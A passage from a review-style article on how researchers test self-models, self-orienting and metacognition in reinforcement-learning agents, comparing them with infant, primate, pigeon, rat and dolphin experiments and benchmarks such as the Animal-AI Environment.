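| Training to increase the gain | −4.9% | 16.3 |
| Training to increase the disagreement | 0.4% | 141.5 |

Both forms of training led to an almost constant action, so there was nothing for the gain to measure. The network with the highest ratio therefore had almost no gain, and Ye accepts that the check is not diagnostic in such cases.

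The check, which replaces actions with zero, can also miss a predictor's real dependence on them. When Ye trained the predictors on large random actions, the gain was 98.8% but the ratio was only 0.95. Ye interprets this as a sign that no functioning causal loop had formed yet, but also explains that the predictor had learned to use the action. The untrained policy produced actions close to zero during the check, so replacing them with zero made little difference. Testers should therefore run the check with varied, large actions.

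### What a positive gain shows

A positive gain shows that information about the action improves prediction. It doesn't show that the agent represents itself, or even that the agent makes the prediction. For example, an engineer could film a remote-controlled toy car, record the commands and train both predictors on a laptop. The gain would be high even though the car would have no self-model.

The chip-placing network would do well for an equally uninteresting reason. A predictor that receives the position the placer has chosen for the next macro can predict the next canvas perfectly, but without that position it usually can't. Any placer whose choices include some randomness will therefore show a gain, while one whose choices depend only on the canvas and the next macro will show none. Neither result depends on whether the placer has a self-model, so both are of little use to a designer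 who wants to certify a restricted system.

Ye's network could allow for its own actions when predicting, but a probe of its activations identified only 12.3% of the moments when it had recently stopped acting, even after training that encouraged it to represent them. When Ye added an input that gave a fading average of the size of the network's recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5%. This improvement is less significant than Ye suggests, because the new input is itself a record of having recently acted. In a separate comparison, the gain was almost the same with this input (80.7%) as without it (81.1%), so a high gain does not show that a network keeps a readable record of its actions.

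Ye considers another experiment decisive. Two networks learned to indicate whether they were acting at that moment. In one, the action depended on the network's own state, and in the other it was random noise with similar statistics. Ye then froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy hardly changed in the first network (95.3% to 94.9%) but fell from 91.9% to 53.9% in the second. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only if it is useful for prediction. However, neither network could have unlearned anything with its weights frozen, so the second network's earlier accuracy may have depended on constant readjustment during training.

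*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) builds on Ye's released code to test what an agent does with the distinction between self-caused and external changes. Han built an agent for which the most comfortable action causes harm later. One version could lastingly change its behaviour after experiencing harm it had caused, and the other could not. Their agency gains were practically equal (0.828 and 0.825). Both avoided the harmful action while they had a stored record of past episodes. After Han erased the record, the first version still avoided the action in all 40 runs and the second in none. Han found a similar difference, 74% compared with 0%, in a task with noisy observations of 24 numbers. In another experiment, an agent with simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do, still avoided harm in 92% of 50 runs after losing the record.

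The difference in behaviour is not surprising, since Han had switched off the second version's only means of lasting learning. But the equal gains show that the measure cannot separate an agent that keeps using the distinction from one that does not.

All of this evidence comes from very small simulations by two researchers, each working alone. Ye's tables report a single run of each experiment, except for the comparison of action choices. Ye also corrected programming errors in two of the three methods after the first version of the paper. Attempts to extend the method to movement in two dimensions failed. Han repeated the basic measurement many times but started from Ye's code, so the check is only partly independent.

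## Tests with several avatars, replays and delayed feedback

In most of the video games that researchers give to RL agents, the player controls a single figure that looks the same every time, so an agent can learn to play well without working out which figure it controls. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, built games that require the agent to work this out. They started from a proposed two-part definition of the self: a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, and the recognition that this body is the one taking the actions. A map of a shopping centre resembles the first part, and the red dot labelled "you are here" resembles the second.

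De Freitas and colleagues gave 124 people several "self-finding" tasks based on simple video games. Each task showed several possible avatars, and players had to identify their own to play effectively. People were nearly optimal at this, while well-known deep RL algorithms that excel at much more complicated games were far from optimal. The researchers suggest that this ability, which they call self-orienting, lets people cope flexibly with new settings. In an earlier version of the paper, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues recommended it as a crucial target for engineers who want to build flexible agents.

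The philosopher L. A. Paul, one of the researchers, thinks people do something similar to these games all the time. In *The computational self*, Paul proposes that people centre on themselves as physical agents in the real world much as players solve "the avatar problem" in a game. Zhou (2023), in *Reverse-engineering the Self*, summarises a related proposal by Paul, De Freitas and two colleagues for building this ability into a machine. Their model keeps the locations of objects separate from the location of the agent. They use the term re-centring for when the agent's picture of the situation stops fitting and the agent replaces it instead of making small corrections.

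### How quickly a player can find itself

Suppose four identical figures stand on a grid. One obeys the player's commands, and the other three, the decoys, move at random in one of four directions at every step. Each decoy has a 1/4 chance of making the commanded move, so its chance of matching n commands in a row is 1/4ⁿ. The expected number of decoys that still match after n commands is 3/4ⁿ.

| Moves | Expected decoys still matching | Chance that no decoy matches | Chance of a correct guess |
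|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the player guesses among the figures that still match. Three moves are nearly always enough.

The player's choice of moves matters if the decoys favour one direction. If they go right 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time, an average of 2.1 decoys will match a move to the right, but only 0.3 will match a move to the left.

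A fixed delay makes the task slower. If the player's figure carries out each command four steps late, the first four moves reveal nothing to a player who knows the delay. After that the numbers fall as before, to 0.75 after five moves, 0.19 after six and 0.05 after seven. A player who knows only that the delay is between zero and four steps has to compare each figure with the commands at five different shifts. The expected number of false matches, each pairing a decoy with a delay, is then

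3 × (1/4ⁿ + 1/4ⁿ⁻¹ + 1/4ⁿ⁻² + 1/4ⁿ⁻³ + 1/4ⁿ⁻⁴),

which gives 1.00, 0.25 and 0.06 after five, six and seven moves. Not knowing the delay therefore adds little to the cost of waiting for it. It does require more memory, because the player has to keep the last five commands instead of one. The commands must also vary, since a player who always presses "right" cannot tell one delay from another.

If the controls are rotated by an unknown amount, pressing the same key repeatedly works well. The first press shows only which way each figure moves. At each later press, a decoy has a 1/4 chance of moving that way again, so the player needs exactly one more move than without the rotation.

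### Slow learning as another explanation

The algorithms may have failed because they adapt too slowly, which would explain a result that looks surprising given the arithmetic. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) describes a class of problems in which the environment draws a hidden "context" at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. The agent has to infer the context by acting. In a self-finding game, the context is which figure the agent controls. A standard deep RL agent learns through small changes to its network's weights over many episodes, but the answer from one episode may be wrong in the next. If the agent also sees only the current picture and has no record of earlier ones, it cannot eliminate any decoys, so it would fail regardless of what else it could represent.

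Other kinds of agent do have the necessary memory. A recurrent policy can summarise its past interaction in the state it carries forward, as *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) explains. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents whose policy receives a record of relevant experience as an extra input. Such an agent can improve as the record grows, even if its weights are frozen. Either kind of agent might learn the elimination procedure if trained on thousands of games with different avatars.

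A fair test would give these agents the same games as the human players. If the agents came close to the optimum, slow adaptation would be the better explanation for the earlier failures. If they still did badly after plenty of varied practice, there would be a much stronger case that they lack the ability to self-orient. The human players also had an advantage, since most adults have spent years moving their own bodies and many have used cursors and game controllers, while an algorithm that starts with random weights has had no such practice.

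A recurrent agent that succeeded would have learned to self-orient, because it would represent which figure it controlled and use this to choose its moves. The disagreement is about whether agents need a separate component for this. The same network could presumably learn which of four levers opens a door, and engineers would not think it needed a separate component to do so.

### Infants watching their own legs

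Developmental psychologists worked out many of the controls for such tests decades ago. Early studies found that five-month-old babies could tell live video of themselves from a recording. But a live image of a face always meets the baby's gaze, while a recorded face looks elsewhere some of the time. The babies might also have moved more or less in the recording than they did in the live video.

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, dealt with both problems. They showed 20 five-month-old babies two screens side by side for four minutes. One screen showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs. Only the legs were visible, and all the babies wore yellow booties. The study used a yoked design, in which each baby's live video became the recording for the next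 baby, so both screens showed legs filmed under the same conditions.

The babies spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, and 16 of the 20 looked at those legs more than at their own. In a second experiment, a tray and a large bib hid the babies' legs from direct view. Twenty more babies spent 66% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, and 17 of them preferred those legs. Since they couldn't see their own legs directly, they must have compared the screen with how their movements felt. Five-month-olds also distinguished live video of their own legs from a recording of themselves, which rules out a simple preference for unfamiliar legs.

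Bahrick and Watson propose that perfect contingency may mark what belongs to oneself, and imperfect contingency the rest of the world. A baby whose leg is tied to a mobile by a ribbon can make the mobile swing, but the mobile never moves exactly as the leg does. The experiments support the claim that babies detect this difference, but do not establish that a baby regards the legs on the screen as its own. It might look longer at the recording only because the recording is less predictable.

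Three-month-olds showed no significant preference as a group, but individual babies divided their attention more unevenly than the five-month-olds did. If half the babies strongly prefer the live screen and half the recording, the group average is 50% and the test does not detect a preference. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can avoid this problem by rewarding one of the two choices.

### Delayed video

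*Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions* reports that three-year-olds can recognise themselves in a mirror but not in video that shows their actions two seconds late. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli explained such results by distinguishing a present self, which the mirror test examines, from a self that extends through time and connects past actions with current ones.

Children usually recognise themselves in delayed video from about the age of four. In *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa (2017) tested whether chimpanzees can too. They put stickers on the heads and faces of five chimpanzees and showed them live or delayed video of themselves. Three of the five consistently removed the stickers while watching the delayed video. They removed stickers much less often during control videos unrelated to their current state, so habitual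 face-touching does not explain the result.

Hirata and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees, like older children, can understand a gap in time between themselves and their image. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the chimpanzees remembered their recent movements and considered that the image might be late. A subject needs to do both to match a delayed image, so a child who fails may be unable to do one of them and still have a self that extends through time.

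The psychologists Koji Toda and Shigeru Watanabe trained pigeons to distinguish live video of themselves from recordings in which they moved differently, then delayed the live video. The pigeons could still tell the two apart after a delay of five to seven seconds, though they did worse as the delay grew. Innovations Report's *Keio University scientists prove pigeons have self-cognitive abilities higher than 3-year-old humans* contrasts this with the three-year-olds' difficulty with a two-second delay. The comparison is unfair because the pigeons had been trained to tell the videos apart, while the children had to recognise themselves.

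In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) describe pigeons as able to detect that a movement is synchronised with their own, but not to understand that the reflection is themselves. On that view, Toda and Watanabe's birds had learned about effects and timing. A delay test can measure this learning without settling whether a pigeon recognises itself.

### Finding the right cursor

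Cursor experiments most closely resemble the self-finding games. The Royal Society's *Chimpanzees are self-starters* (2011) describes how researchers at Kyoto University showed chimpanzees two moving cursors, and the animals had to work out which one they controlled. The chimpanzees succeeded, but according to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*, they did worse than random guessing when the researchers added a slight delay or tilted the cursor's direction relative to the trackball.

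An animal that doesn't know which cursor is its own should perform at chance. A score below chance suggests that the chimpanzees were following a misleading cue, or that they had found their cursor but could not steer it. Chimpanzees also took longer to find their cursor when the other one happened to be heading for their intended target, but people did not. The chimpanzees seem to have identified their cursor partly by whether it went where they meant it to go.

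In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, Couchman (2012) used a task that separates finding a cursor from steering it. Forty students and four rhesus monkeys moved a cursor with a joystick while a second cursor partly matched their movements. They then had to pick the cursor they had controlled. Both species could do this, although rhesus monkeys usually fail the mirror test.

Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up* describes a later version with six monkeys and three kinds of distractor. Some partly matched the joystick, some moved at random, and some moved exactly opposite to it. The opposite cursor is particularly useful because it depends on the joystick as closely as the real one does. To tell the two apart, a subject must detect that a cursor responds to its commands and also know which way its own cursor should go.

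In *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2021) had people and macaques learn by trial and error to sort events on a screen by whether their own response had controlled a launch. Subjects did not have to choose a cursor, and no object on the screen needed to represent them. Success is therefore evidence that they could tell which effects they controlled, but not that they could locate themselves on the screen.

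### A protocol for an agent without language

*The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* warns that results on tasks like these may reflect ordinary reward learning or sensitivity to contingency. It lists yoked, delayed and distorted feedback among the available experimental designs. All three are easy to reproduce in software.

A test could use a grid with a goal in the middle and four candidate avatars, one on each side of the goal. The agent earns a reward only when its own avatar reaches the goal. The correct first move is different for each candidate, so an agent that has not identified its avatar can do no better than guess. The tester then adds the following controls.

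| What the tester changes | Shortcut explanation removed |
|---|---|
| Makes the candidates identical and shuffles their positions and their order in the input data | The agent recognises its avatar by appearance, position or place in a list |
| Has the decoys replay the avatar's movements from earlier episodes | The agent picks the figure that moves like a trained player |
| Varies the delay, including delays that never occurred in training | The agent picks whichever figure moves straight after a command |
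| Rotates the controls | The agent relies on a fixed link between each command and one direction |
| Transfers control to another figure in mid-episode, without a visible sign | The agent found a cue at the start and has followed the same figure since |
| Gives the agent control of no figure in some episodes | The agent prefers a figure for reasons unrelated to control |

The replays are necessary because a trained agent usually heads for the goal, while random decoys wander. But replays work badly if the agent always plays the same way. If it repeats 90% of its moves from the recorded episode, a replay has a 73% chance of matching three commands in a row, compared with 1.6% for a random decoy. The agent can overcome this by starting with a few unpredictable moves. A fixed testing routine would not help, because the replays would contain it too. Unpredictable opening moves that bring the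 avatar no closer to the goal would therefore be good evidence that the agent was trying to find out which avatar it controls.

If feedback is delayed and the avatar stands still until the first command takes effect, the agent can immediately tell it apart from the moving decoys. The tester should make the avatar move like a decoy during the delay.

Transferring control between figures shows whether the agent keeps checking which one it controls. Suppose the avatar obeys 90% of commands and otherwise goes in one of the three wrong directions, and control transfers about once in every hundred moves. The agent is confident that it controls figure A, but then A disobeys a command and figure B obeys it. A decoy is 7.5 times as likely as the avatar to make a given wrong move, and the avatar is 3.6 times as likely as a decoy to make the right one. Together, these ratios multiply the odds that the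 agent now controls B rather than A by 27, from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 11. A second such move raises the odds to about 2.5 to 1. A good player should therefore keep treating A as its avatar after one such move but switch to B after two. An agent that never switches has stopped checking, while switching after every error ignores how often the avatar disobeys.

The reward must also depend on the agent identifying the right figure. In the coloured-cube test for vision-language models described in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), other agents in the room can have the same body colour as the tested agent. If the tested agent mistook a same-coloured agent for itself, it would still choose the correct cube.

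Even with all these controls, the agent might represent its avatar only as the thing it can move, like a tool. To test this, the tester could add a shadow, a fifth figure that makes exactly the same moves as the avatar from a different starting place, so that contingency cannot separate the two. The tester could then scatter traps that end the episode if the avatar touches them but do nothing to the shadow. An agent that had learned about traps in games without a shadow could use one harmless collision to tell which figure was which. If it then steered only the avatar around the traps, it would be distinguishing the figure whose collisions have consequences for it from another that it controls equally well.

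## Animal cognition test batteries given to reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that loses a game with four possible avatars may have failed to identify its own avatar, or it may have identified the avatar but steered it badly. A single score can't distinguish between these failures. Comparative psychologists, who compare mental abilities across species, therefore use test batteries, which are sets of many tasks that require the same ability but otherwise differ. An agent that passes every task is unlikely to be relying on a shortcut that works on only a few. If it fails some, the pattern of failures helps show which skill it lacked.

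The largest batteries for RL agents test knowledge of objects rather than knowledge of the self. Many of their tasks test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. They are still useful for evaluating the practice of using animal tests on RL agents, because researchers have checked how well a battery detects object permanence when they already know which agents have it.

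### The Animal-AI Environment

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated animal laboratory. The agent is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It sees the arena from its own position, and at each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn by 6°, do both or do nothing. Green and yellow balls serve as food. If the agent touches a red zone, it is penalised and the trial ends. It usually loses a little reward at every step, which represents hunger. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, or turn out the lights, which blanks the agent's view.

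The standard set contains 300 tasks in three variants each, arranged in ten levels.

| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward, or wait for it |
| 3. Static obstacles | Find food behind or among objects |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where food must be, or get it down from a support |
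| 6. Generalisation | Solve tasks like those above with different colours |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve tasks from levels 1–5 with the lights out some of the time |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the option with the most food |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools to get food |

These tasks were first used in the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. It attracted over 60 entrants, according to *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024). Entrants had to train their agents without seeing the tests. For comparison, 59 children aged six to ten played four tasks from each level. The two best agents beat the children at food retrieval and roughly matched them on preferences, but the children did significantly better overall.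 Levels 8, 9 and 10 were hard for both the children and the agents. The tasks imitate animal experiments, but Voudouris and colleagues give no animal scores to compare with these results.

They later ran four more agents on all 900 tasks. One acted at random, and another followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food it detected. The other two used the RL algorithms PPO and Dreamer-v3 and trained for 25 million steps, which included practice on one variant of every task. Despite this practice, Dreamer-v3 would have finished only 25th of 64 in the competition, just ahead of the rule-following agent in 27th. The random agent would have come 60th and PPO 61st.

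PPO's failure does not show that the algorithm is incapable of these tasks, because the competition's winner and runner-up both used customised versions of it. Passing a task may also not require the ability it is meant to test. The hand-written agent had no map of the arena, yet it was competitive on level 7, whose name suggests that success requires an internal model. An agent can presumably pass some of those tasks by continuing in the same direction until the lights return.

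### Inferring an ability from passes and failures

O-PIAAGETS, a battery for object permanence, contains over 13,000 tasks with hidden rewards and many more without. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) used 2,188 tasks from the battery, including three kinds with hidden rewards. In the first, which comes from experiments on primates, a reward drops behind one of three barriers, and the agent has to choose a ramp and cannot come back. In the second, the reward falls into one of up to twelve holes. The third comes from experiments on day-old chicks. A reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward changes course and disappears behind a wall. When the lights come back on, only one wall is large enough to hide it.

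The control tasks have similar ramps and hazards but leave the reward visible, for example by making the barriers transparent. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 controls but only 6 of 20 tasks with the reward hidden behind one of three barriers. It can manage the ramps about 90% of the time, so it must be choosing the right barrier in about one-third (0.3 ÷ 0.9) of the hidden-reward tasks, the same rate as guessing. If it had passed only 7 of the 20 controls, its 6 passes with a hidden reward would suggest that it usually chose the right barrier but was bad at ramps.

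Bayesian triangulation extends this reasoning to many abilities at once. The researcher first lists what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is, how small it is and how long it stays out of sight. If a task needs several abilities together, the method multiplies the chances of meeting each demand:

P(pass) = P(reaches the reward) × P(sees well enough) × P(keeps track of the hidden reward).

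Most of these chances depend on the gap between an ability and the matching demand, through the function

σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The method gives an agent with a memory ability of 2.5 seconds an 82% chance of remembering a reward that vanished for one second, and an 18% chance if it vanished for four. It also allows for random errors and a preference for turning left or right. It starts with few assumptions about the agent's abilities, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations of abilities that best predict the agent's passes and failures. It needs results from only one agent, whereas many psychological methods compare a subject with a population.

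Burden and colleagues first applied a simple version of the method to 68 competition entrants on 69 easy tasks. Two entrants, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, had the same overall score, passing 54% of the tasks, but the method estimated that Juohmaru was better at navigation (2.50 compared with 1.50, on a scale up to 5.3) and worse at seeing small rewards (0.92 compared with 1.32, on a scale up to 1.9). The uncertainty in each estimate was about as large as the difference between the agents, so 69 tasks were too few to be confident in these differences.

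### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knew what the real entrants could do, so the researchers could not tell whether such estimates were right. To test the method, they split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents, each simply a rule for generating passes and failures, and Team B tried to work out the rules from the results alone.

| Type of agent | Number | Example | Team B's success |
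|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every task half the time | Identified all five |
| One specific weakness | 11 | Tracks hidden objects but usually fails if there is lava | Identified most |
| Competent in some settings | 12 | Finds hidden rewards only in the three-barrier tasks | Partly identified |
| Fraudster | 2 | Goes to the place where it last saw the reward | Judged both to have object permanence |

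Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28, but only 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used features in the team's model.

The fraudsters' rule works on every task except some of the chick tasks, where it leads them into lava. Only 36 of the tasks were chick tasks with a hidden reward, so one fraudster still passed 99% overall. But the pattern of its failures was evidence against it. If a competent agent failed at random, the chance that its first five failures would all be among those 36 tasks is about one in a billion. Team B's model couldn't detect this pattern because it didn't record each task's type. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on the rest, which would catch these fraudsters, but only because somebody had already thought of their strategy.

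Another of the invented agents shows that a model can predict an agent's results well while being wrong about which abilities the agent lacks. This agent could find hidden rewards in the three-barrier tasks but in no others. Those happened to be the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so Team B concluded that the agent was bad at platforms and probably lacked object permanence. Team B's forecasts for tasks it had not used were still excellent, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for forecasts based on the agent's overall pass rate.

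Inventing results tests the statistics cheaply. It does not show that a trained network would behave like one of the 30 rules.

### What a rival can see

In a well-known experiment, two chimpanzees faced each other from separate cages with food between them. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food that both can reach. When the experimenters hid one piece from the dominant animal but not the subordinate, the subordinate got more food, apparently because it considered what its rival could see.

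Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted a food-competition test for an agent on a grid. The agent plays the subordinate. It gains 1,000 points for reaching food that the dominant figure cannot see and loses 1,000 for reaching food that the dominant figure can see. To choose correctly, the agent has to combine the food's position with the dominant figure's position and direction.

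Labash and colleagues varied the agent's vision and its actions. An agent with self-centred vision received the positions of objects relative to itself, while one with overhead vision received them on a fixed map. Actions were either self-centred (forward, back, left and right) or tied to the map (north, south, east and west). Each kind of agent trained for 20 million steps.

Agents with self-centred vision and self-centred actions fetched unseen food in 93% of trials and left seen food alone in 99%. Agents with overhead vision and compass actions did so in 78% and 96%, and agents with overhead vision and self-centred actions had similar results. Agents with self-centred vision and compass actions fetched unseen food in only 33% of trials. The figures for unseen food are more informative, because an agent that never approached food would score perfectly on avoidance.

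The map worked better than self-centred vision, however, when the researchers trained a network only to judge whether the dominant figure could see the food. With the map, the network was over 90% accurate after four passes through the training examples, whereas with self-centred vision it reached only about 83% after twenty. The agents with maps therefore seem to have had difficulty turning what they saw into movement.

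An agent whose vision and actions are both self-centred can approach food in front of it by moving forward, without representing its own position. If it sees a map instead, it has to relate its position to that of the food. But Labash and colleagues put the agent's position in a separate layer of the input, so, unlike players in self-finding games, it never had to work out which figure it was.

The agents with self-centred vision and compass actions had a different problem, because they received no information about which way they were facing. They could have worked it out, since they always started facing east and each move turned them to face the way they went. Keeping track of their direction would have amounted to a very small self-model and earned them a lot of reward, but training did not reliably produce it. The result covers only one network design, so it doesn't show that RL agents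 in general cannot learn it.

Labash and colleagues concede that their agents probably used simpler cues instead of reconstructing what the dominant could see. The chimpanzees solved the problem without training on it, while the agents practised it for thousands of episodes. The researchers call the agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, one level below what the same behaviour would indicate in an untrained child or chimpanzee.

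### Limbed agents and language models

A ball that turns and rolls is of little use for studying a body model. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) replaces it with a soft four-legged agent that has eight joints and, by default, receives their angles as input. The environment keeps the ten levels and adds an easier introduction to food and a level called Body Awareness, in which the agent must cross rough ground to reach food. The paper reports no results from trained agents.

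Passing the "Body Awareness" level does not establish body awareness, because a network trained end to end can learn to cross rough ground by reacting to its joint angles, without a general model of its legs. A better task would put the same agent in bodies of different sizes and have it choose, before touching a narrow gap, between a short route through the gap and a longer one around it. If the agent took the short route only when its current body would fit, that would be some evidence that it represented its own width.

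Mecattaf and colleagues put three language models from 2024 in the original arena and gave them the 40 tasks the children had played. The models wrote short scripts of movements, such as turning 90° and going forward ten units. They passed some of the easiest tasks but did worse than the children and never beat the competition's top ten. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date. The controls were also clumsy, because a model received only one new picture after each script and could turn past the food without seeing it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, steering may have been harder than the cognitive problem.

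### What changes when the subject is artificial

Laboratory animals can usually already move, see and want food, so an experimenter can often ignore the lack of these abilities as a reason for failure. An RL agent may lack any of them. Voudouris and colleagues built a simulated version of the chamber in which rats learn to press a lever, and a PPO agent never learned to press the button without first practising on easier tasks. A tester therefore has to show that an agent can do the basic parts of a task before interpreting its failure on the whole task. O-PIAAGETS includes hundreds of simple tasks for this purpose.

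Artificial agents can also exploit how the software draws the arena. If every ramp is purple, an agent may learn to approach purple objects rather than what a ramp is for. Varying the colours helps, but the tester also has to record them. One of Team A's invented agents usually failed when a barrier was very green. Team B had left colour out of its model, so it attributed the failures to a slight weakness with lava.

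Despite these difficulties, engineers can know an agent's entire history. If every reward in training lay where the agent had last seen it, they have good reason to suspect that the agent uses the fraudsters' strategy. They can then train two copies of the agent for the same amount of time, one with rewards that move while out of sight and one without. Any difference between the copies would show whether the original had merely lacked that experience. Engineers can also give each task to a fresh copy, which prevents learning from one task to the next, whereas children who play forty tasks in a row may improve as they go. These advantages depend on access, however, and Burden and colleagues knew nothing about how the 68 competition entrants worked.

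### Which parts of a self-model the batteries reach

The Animal-AI tasks come closest to testing whether an agent models the effects of its own actions. To use a block as a tool, an agent may need to predict what will happen when it pushes the block. Tasks with the lights out can reward an agent for keeping track of where it is, although the hand-written agent did well on that level without doing so. Neither kind of task requires the agent to distinguish itself from other candidates. The 2026 mirror benchmarks do test this, but with agents that have language.

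None of the ten levels is designed to measure confidence. Metacognition tasks let a subject benefit from declining a task it would fail, but an agent earns nothing by declining in these levels. The levels also do not test whether an agent represents its training situation. Some agents may have learned how long an episode lasts, because reward falls with time, but the published pass rates would not show this.

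Even a battery that covered every aspect could miss how they work together. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, find that the object-understanding benchmarks they reviewed can detect separate abilities but not a failure to combine them. They add that giving an agent the output of one ability as an input does part of the cognitive work for it. Labash and colleagues did this when they gave the agent its own position on a separate map. A combined test for a self-model could put several bodies that differ only in size on an overhead view, with a narrow gap between them and the food. The agent would have to find out which body it controlled and then judge whether that body would fit through.

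## Tests of whether an animal or agent knows what it knows

Psychologists test metacognition, which the Animal-AI levels leave out, by adding an opt-out response to a task. The subject can answer and get a large reward if correct, or decline and get a small, certain one. If it declines mainly the trials it would have got wrong, it may have information about its own chance of success.

The rewards determine when declining pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs 1 point and declining earns 0.2. A subject with probability p of being right can expect

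p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points from answering. This is less than 0.2 when p is below 0.6, so the subject should then decline. In general, the break-even probability is

(d − w) ÷ (c − w),

where c, w and d are the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and declining. If the experimenter raises d to 0.5, the break-even point moves to 0.75, and a subject that tracks its chance of success should decline more often.

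### Declining a hard trial

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tested a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. Natua pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third response let him escape to an easier trial. The researchers brought the low tones closer to 2,100 Hz until he could barely hear the difference. Natua escaped mostly near this limit, with a peak at about 2,086 Hz (roughly a tenth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz), and people behaved almost identically.

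Smith et al. (2019) add that Natua hesitated and wavered most at the same pitches, which they regard as a symptom of uncertainty. This behavior may also have helped him to pass. A dolphin that has learned to escape when it feels itself wavering is using information about its movements, which is not quite the same as information about its knowledge.

Natua heard the tone before he chose, so the sound itself could have prompted him to escape. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) made two macaques choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and waited. On two-thirds of trials it could then take the test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take it. The test showed the original picture among three others. A correct choice earned a peanut, an error earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food. The monkeys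 declined more often after long delays, and they were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. When Hampton showed no picture at the start of a trial, they declined more often from the first session.

Foote and Crystal adapted this design for eight rats in 2007. According to *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019), a rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. The hardest noises to classify lasted 3.62 and 4.42 seconds. The rat earned six pellets for pressing the correct lever, none for pressing the wrong one, and three for declining the test. The rats declined hard tests more often than easy ones. Their accuracy also fell more steeply with difficulty when they could not decline.

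Only three rats contributed to these results. The other five took the test 97.8% of the time, and Foote and Crystal concluded that they had not learned how to decline. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Metacognition in the Rat*, argues that these five had found the best strategy. Declining earns half the reward of a correct answer (3 ÷ 6), and a rat can be right half the time by pressing levers at random. A rat with any idea of the answer therefore earns more on average by taking the test.

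According to the post's reading of the charts, the three remaining rats were right on about 75% of the hardest tests they chose to take, but just under 50% of those they were forced to take. One of them declined only about 15% of the hardest tests. Even if it would have failed every test it declined, its accuracy on forced tests should have been at least 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%, so avoiding likely errors cannot explain the whole gap. Losing the option to decline may have disrupted the rat's behaviour, or there may have been too few trials for a reliable estimate.

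### Wagers and second looks

In some tests, the animal bets on an answer it has already given. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a test in which Kornell, Son and Terrace showed macaques six pictures in turn, then nine together, one of which came from the first set. The monkey touched the picture it remembered, then chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors. They might have judged their memory directly or learned that slow answers are often wrong.

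Waiting time can serve as a wager too, and it gives a number instead of a yes or no. The experimenter delays the reward unpredictably and lets the subject give up and start a new trial. Adam Kepecs and his colleagues used this method with rats that judged mixtures of odours. To see why confidence should affect waiting, suppose that rewards for correct answers arrive at a steady rate after an average of 2 seconds, and that a new trial is worth 0.1 rewards per second. If no reward has come after t seconds, the probability that the answer was right has fallen from p to

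p exp(−t/2) ÷ [p exp(−t/2) + 1 − p].

The subject should leave when this probability drops below 0.2, because waiting then earns less than 0.1 rewards per second. A subject that began 90% sure should wait about 7.2 seconds, and one that began 60% sure should wait about 3.6 seconds.

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports time wagers by four macaques in a perception task and a memory task over 20 days. The researchers calculated metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well a subject's wagers separate its correct answers from its errors, relative to its performance on the task. A score of zero means the wagers carry no information about correctness. All four monkeys scored above zero in both tasks.

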